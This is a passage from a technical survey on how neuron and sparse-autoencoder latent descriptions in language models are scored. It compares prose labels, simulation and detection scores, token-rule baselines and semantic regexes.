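An output description can't replace a rule on the input, because it doesn't predict when the unit fires. In the 10 million tokens used to test the *an* neuron, *an* occurred about 12,000 times, but it was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times. If the neuron fired exactly when the model predicted *an*, the rule "fires just before *an*" would have a precision of at most 12.5%. A unit can also stay off when the model predicts its word, as the latent that predicts a repeat of *board* did.

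Output descriptions are also harder to verify token by token. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) build descriptions from transcoder weights, listing both the tokens that activate a latent and the tokens it promotes. They run each candidate input token through the model and keep it only if the latent activates. They have no equivalent check for the promoted tokens, which they call potentially noisy and treat as optional.

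Some units have a clear effect that vocabulary projection can't show. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium has large output weights but changes the token scores less than any other neuron in the model. Gurnee and colleagues found that raising its activation makes the final normalisation step shrink all the scores together. If two tokens' scores differ by 2, the odds between them are about 7 to 1, and halving the scores reduces the odds to about 3 to 1. The neuron therefore makes the model less certain without favouring any word. Another neuron, in layer 4, makes a head in the next layer attend to the start-of-text marker, which largely switches the head off.

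In Gemma 2, the latents that Liu and Deng found to direct attention in the next layer tended to have no clear group of output tokens. A unit can therefore have a describable function even when neither an input rule nor a vocabulary projection describes it.

A low score for an input rule is weak evidence that a unit is uninterpretable. N2G's token graphs scored worst in late layers, where prediction and suppression neurons are common in GPT-2, so some neurons with poor graphs may have one-line output descriptions. Projecting their output weights onto the vocabulary would show how many do.

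## Token rules as a baseline for prose labels

Most published descriptions of neurons and latents are English sentences that a language model wrote after reading activating examples. A prose label can cover things that a token rule can't, such as a topic, but testing it usually requires another language model to judge where it applies. A label can also score well on the usual tests by naming a single word, and a token rule could match that word without a language model.

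### Scoring a label by simulation

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), they ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through the model and picked the five with the highest activations for each neuron. GPT-4 then wrote a short description of each neuron from its five excerpts and its activations on them.

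To score the description, GPT-4 then simulated the neuron by predicting its activation at each token, given only the description and an excerpt. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations over ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random.

A more demanding score puts the simulated activations into the running model:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

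D(simulated) measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move when the simulated activations replace the real ones. D(average) measures the same thing when the neuron's average activation replaces the real ones. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that does no better than the constant average scores 0. This is the substitution test applied to one neuron. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

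Most labels scored poorly. The average score for neurons in layer 10 was 0.147. In its summary, OpenAI reports over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8 but describes most of them as "not very interesting".

Bills and colleagues also searched layer 10 for directions that are easier to label than single neurons. They labelled a random direction, adjusted it to fit the simulator's predictions better, and repeated the process. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average. The score does not penalize directions that respond only to one word, so the search may have raised scores partly by finding token detectors.

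### A label that covers every "stop"

Gao and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates on "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covers every "stop" still gets a high simulation score, because the five top excerpts all contain a phrase like "don't stop", and the label is wrong about a random excerpt only if that excerpt contains another kind of "stop".

Suppose the word occurs outside these phrases once in 20,000 tokens, nine times as often as the neuron fires. Five random excerpts contain 320 tokens in total, so they include a false match only about 1.6% of the time, and the label gets a perfect score in nearly every test. On ordinary text, however, its precision is 10%, and its predictions correlate with the neuron's firings at about 0.32.

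The opposite mistake is to make the label too narrow. A label that mentions only "don't stop" would have high precision but miss "can't stop". Simulation catches this error more easily, because the missed phrase is likely to be among the top excerpts.

### Lookup tables as competitors

Bills and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with predictors that use only the current token. One was a lookup table of the neuron's average activation on each token. They also had GPT-4 write labels from the top entries in this table instead of whole excerpts. Atkinson and Feucht report that scores were generally low and fell with depth.

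The table of average activations is a stronger baseline than the one Foote and colleagues built, which stores each token's highest activation. Suppose a neuron fires at full strength on every *halt* and on one *stop* in ten, and *stop* is ten times as common as *halt*. A table of highest activations gives both words the same value and explains about 18% of the variance on ordinary text. A table of averages gives *stop* a tenth of the value of *halt* and explains about 55%. With enough data, no predictor that uses only the current token can do better than the table of averages, so its score measures how much of the activation depends on that token.

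Anything a good label explains beyond the token baseline must come from context, so comparing neurons with token baselines can also help find interesting ones. According to the credits of Bills and colleagues' paper, one of the researchers found many non-trivial neurons this way, including some for similes. A token lookup table would poorly predict a neuron that fires on *like* only in comparisons, because most uses of *like* would be false alarms.

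### Strict tests of the best labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels with a simulation score of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the label covers, and the researchers put these into sentences to see whether the neuron fired. They also collected text on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the label covered it. For labels about spelling, they used regular expressions instead of GPT-3.5, which often made mistakes about the characters in a word.

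The labels had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. One neuron labeled "years, specifically four-digit years" fired on *1959* but not on *2003*. Among these labels, the simulation score did not predict F1 (correlation −0.1). However, all 300 had high simulation scores, and a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation.

The recall test is harsh because it counts any activation above zero as a firing, while GPT-4 wrote the labels from each neuron's strongest activations. The precision score also doesn't measure precision on ordinary text, because a list of 20 examples gives *2003* and a rare year equal weight. The test does check for false alarms on the right words, which are those the label covers.

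Huang and colleagues then tested whether they could use the labels to find neurons that matter for a task. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The team copied in the activations of selected neurons from a prompt with a different year and checked whether the answer changed to match. They selected neurons either by the scores of labels that mention the concept, by how strongly the neurons' activations tracked the concept's tokens, or at random.

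On most tasks, neurons selected by label had about as much effect as random ones, while those selected by token activation had far more. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by token activation accounted for 80% of the effect. The comparison favours the token method because it chose neurons using the test inputs, whereas GPT-4 wrote its labels without knowing the task. It would be fairer to choose neurons using some years and test them on others. Even so, a label such as "years" should pick out better neurons than random selection does.

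Ambiguous wording causes some of the trouble. More than 30% of the labels in OpenAI's full set contain "related to", which leaves open how close the relation must be. The label "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" doesn't make clear whether the neuron should fire on question marks. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in an existing formal language, such as a programming language.

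### Detection, fuzzing and the price of precision

Simulation requires a prediction at every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues replaced it with simpler yes-or-no questions. Llama 3.1 70B writes a label from 40 activating passages of 32 tokens each. For the detection score, a language model reads the label and decides whether each passage in a set activates the latent. For fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the latent activates on the marked tokens.

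To compare labelling methods, Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 100 non-activating passages and 100 activating ones that covered the whole range from weak to strong. Labels written from only the strongest examples did worse on weak activations, which a test on top examples would have missed. Human ratings of 81 labels agreed best with fuzzing scores (rank correlation 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

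Detection includes more non-activating text than simulation does, but it wouldn't reliably expose the flaw in the "stop" label either. A hundred random passages contain 3,200 tokens, so under the earlier assumptions they would include a plain "stop" about 15% of the time. Even when they did, one error among 200 passages would lower the score by half a percentage point.

A better estimate of precision needs much more text, and the cost of using a language model matters at that scale. Paulo and colleagues recorded activations on 10 million tokens. In that much text, "every *stop*" would match about 560 times, and an ordinary text search could find all the matches in one pass. Since the activations are already on disk, counting how many matches are real firings takes almost no computation.

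To apply a label to the same text, a language model has to read 3,125 times as many passages as in the 100-passage test. At the prices Paulo and colleagues list for Llama 70B, detection on all 10 million tokens would cost about $1.8 million for a dictionary of 100,000 latents, and token-by-token simulation would cost about $58 million. Prices have changed since, but the model would still have to read the whole text for every label.

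Token rules could also reduce the amount of text a language model has to read to test a prose label. A search for *stop* would find the passages where the neuron stays off, and the model could then decide whether the label covers them. In a July 2024 blog post, EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' work, described text that activates latents with similar directions as another source of hard cases. Such text may activate the original latent too, and EleutherAI had not yet properly accounted for this.

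The same post proposed removing simple latents before writing labels. For latents whose main activations fall on at most 20 distinct tokens, the team put each token among 19 random ones and checked whether the latent still fired. A substantial share of latents in GPT-2's early layers still fired. For these latents, a word list gives most of the information that a label would.

Recent papers often report several scores, and Boggust and colleagues use six. One of these, clarity, compares activations on random texts with activations on texts that a language model writes to match a description. It should penalise the "stop" label if the model writes sentences such as "the bus stop is closed". But if the model writes mostly "don't stop", the bad label would get a good score, a risk that EleutherAI raises about such tests.

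Labelling has also become more efficient. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) fine-tunes models to describe their own latents. The fine-tuned models match a baseline that borrows descriptions from the most similar SAE latents, while using 0.8% as much training data. This comparison doesn't test whether their descriptions beat a list of words.

### Good scores for untrained models

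A high average label score doesn't show that the model has learned anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares SAEs for trained Pythia models with SAEs for copies with random weights. The models have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and tested labels for 100 latents from each SAE.

The fuzzing results for trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model, but the randomised versions did worse in the smallest. Bricken and colleagues had also found that label scores clearly distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one, so the overlap may be confined to larger models.

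In a control experiment, the paper gives each token in a trained model a new random vector every time it occurs, so two occurrences of *weather* have unrelated vectors. Labels for this version scored close to chance. A randomised model, whose labels do score well, still gives both occurrences the same input vector. Consistent token vectors are apparently enough for good label scores, even when no layer has learned anything.

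That fits the paper's finding of single-token latents at every depth in randomised models. The paper argues that the average label score can't distinguish token patterns from more abstract ones, but it doesn't conclude that SAEs on trained models find only token patterns. A token rule for each latent could help distinguish them, because it should do nearly as well as the label in a randomised model and clearly worse in the later layers of a trained one.

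However, not every token-like latent gets a good label. Paulo and colleagues found lower scores in the earliest layers, where such latents are common. One layer-0 latent has the label "Various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects", with a detection score of 0.70 and a fuzzing score of 0.57. When a latent fires on unrelated words, a list can cover them all but a short phrase can't. The latents that raise the average probably fire on one word or a named group, such as the days of the week.

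### Semantic regexes

Boggust and colleagues designed a small formal language because prose descriptions are vague. They went through thousands of latents on Neuronpedia, a website that shows latents and their activating texts, and added a component to the language whenever a pattern kept recurring. A description consists of three basic elements, which can be combined with several modifiers.

| Component | Notation | What it matches |
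|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | The exact string "color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | Forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | `[:field color:]` | Members of the category, such as "red" and "blue" |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}(…)` | The pattern in brackets, but only in text about politics |
| Sequence | Two patterns side by side | One pattern followed by the other |
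| Alternation | `\|` | Either pattern |
| Optional | `?` | The preceding pattern, or nothing |

Take a latent that fires on a politician's last name when it follows a title. An activating text might contain "Chancellor Merkel", which two symbols would match exactly:

`[:symbol Chancellor:][:symbol Merkel:]`

This misses "Senator Warren", so the description needs categories in place of the two words:

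`[:field political title:][:field last name:]`

It now covers both phrases but not "Professor Merkel". To include "Chancellor Angela Merkel", one could add an optional first name:

`[:field political title:][:field first name:]?[:field last name:]`

The notation doesn't show which part of the phrase the latent fires on. A field can also be as ambiguous as a prose label, because GPT-4o-mini has to decide what it covers, such as whether "Judge" is a political title. For example, `[:field musician:]` describes a latent that fires on names such as Taylor Swift, but a reader could reasonably expect it to fire on "guitarist" too. A description made only of symbols could run as an ordinary text search, although the language still doesn't specify whether "fruit" also matches "Fruit".

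#### Accuracy and length

Boggust and colleagues compared semantic regexes with two kinds of prose label on 100 latents per layer from three dictionaries, one for GPT-2 small and two for Gemma-2-2B. They conclude that the regexes are as accurate as prose, but their tests support this for only five of the 18 combinations of score and dictionary. With a margin of 5%, the tests showed that regexes were no worse than prose on clarity for all three dictionaries, on detection for GPT-2, and on one other score for the larger Gemma dictionary. For the other 13 combinations, the tests neither showed that regexes were worse nor ruled it out.

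The regexes were shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for the two kinds of prose. They were also more consistent: when GPT-4o-mini described the same latent from different random samples of its activating text, it produced identical regexes 34% of the time, compared with 12% and 0% for prose. Identical descriptions make it easier to find duplicate latents, such as two Gemma latents in different layers that both have the regex `[:symbol Advertisement:]`.

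A formal description also lets researchers measure what its meaning-based parts contribute. They could replace each field with the words that matched it in the activating examples, then score both versions on new text. If the word lists scored as well, the fields would have added nothing the test could detect.

#### Complexity by layer

Counting the components of a regex gives a rough measure of a latent's complexity. Across 1,000 latents per layer, the average number of components rose with depth, with fewer single-element descriptions and more combinations in later layers. Lexemes became less common with depth, and fields became more common. This agrees with the token-based studies, which found most single-token units early in the network.

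A description can also be complex because the language model that wrote it hasn't found the pattern. For some mixed latents, GPT-4o-mini joined unrelated symbols with a long series of "or"s. Measuring complexity only for latents with accurate descriptions would help separate this failure from complexity in the latent itself.

#### The user study

Boggust and colleagues also tested whether people could use the descriptions. They gave 24 AI experts descriptions of 12 GPT-2 latents and asked for three phrases that should activate each latent and one near miss that shouldn't. They scored each answer by subtracting the activation on the near miss from the highest activation on the three phrases.

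People did as well or better with regexes for 9 of the 12 latents. If the two formats were equally good, this would happen by chance at least 7% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. The team also chose latents with accurate descriptions in both formats, which excludes cases where one format fails completely.

One participant's mistake shows how extra detail in a prose label can mislead. The latent fires on variants of "expected to", and its prose label added that the phrase indicates anticipation about the future. The participant took this as a condition and offered, as a near miss, a sentence that merely mentioned the phrase, but the latent fired strongly. The regex, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, did not include the detail about anticipation.

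Prose worked better for a latent that fires on days of the week in full sentences. Given the regex `[:field days of the week:]`, many participants wrote just "Monday", which activated the latent only slightly. The prose label mentioned specific events and led participants to write longer phrases. Participants asked more questions about how to read the prose labels than about how to read the regexes, which is some evidence against Huang and colleagues' concern that a restricted language would require special training.

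### Reporting the gain over a token rule

A label's score is easier to interpret next to the score of the best token rule for the same unit on the same text. The label's gain is its score minus the rule's. In an invented example, the label for a latent that activates on one word has an F1 of 0.90 and the best token rule has 0.92, so the gain is −0.02. For a latent that activates on a topic, the label has 0.60 and the rule 0.20, so the gain is 0.40.

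| Invented example | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Latents that follow one word | 80 | 30 |
| Latents that follow a topic | 20 | 70 |
| Average F1 of labels | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Average F1 of best token rules | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Average gain | 0.06 | 0.27 |

A researcher looking for latents about deception or medical advice would probably prefer dictionary B, even though dictionary A has better label scores. A word list could do the work of most labels in A, while most labels in B describe something that word lists miss.

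The label's score and the rule's score should appear beside the gain. When the rule already scores 0.92, no label can improve on it by more than 0.08, so a small gain may mean that the label is poor or that there was little left to explain. Dividing the gain by the largest possible gain, (label − rule)/(1 − rule), corrects for this, but the ratio becomes unstable as the rule's score approaches 1.

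The result also depends on how much data the rule is built from. A lookup table built from millions of tokens has an unfair advantage over a label written from five excerpts. A rule built from the same five excerpts may memorise their wording, as Foote and colleagues' 5-gram table did, and almost any label would show a large gain over a rule that weak. Building one rule from the label's own examples and another from a large sample would give a range for the label's gain.

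### What a token baseline misses

A token rule can have a higher F1 than a prose label and still be useless to a reader. A lookup table for GPT-2 can have 50,257 entries, and the skip-gram lists for attention latents contain about a hundred rules. If an eight-word label scores 0.05 less than such a table, most people would rather have the label. One remedy is to limit the rule to, for example, five tokens, as Voita and colleagues did when counting token detectors. The gain would then be a comparison between two descriptions that a person can read.

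Even a short list may not show what its entries have in common. *Monday*, *Tuesday* and *Thursday* could come from a latent for days of the week, for working days or for those three words. A label specifies one of these, so unlike a bare list, it also makes predictions about words that weren't in the examples. Those predictions can be wrong, as with content labels that fail on the same sentence in another script.

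This advantage may not appear in the gain. If the test text uses the same vocabulary as the examples, a list of car words will do as well as the label "text about cars". The difference appears only on text with new words, such as the names of recent models. A fair comparison therefore needs some test text from a different source or period. A user study like the one for semantic regexes, with token lists as a third format, would test the readability objection.

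A gain near zero can also come from a unit that is better described by its output. Paulo and colleagues describe a Gemma 2 9B latent that makes the model write words about reputation but has no simple pattern in its inputs. Its label had a detection score of 0.6, not far above chance. They also intervened on latents and scored the labels by the effect on the text the model wrote. Latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than those with high ones.
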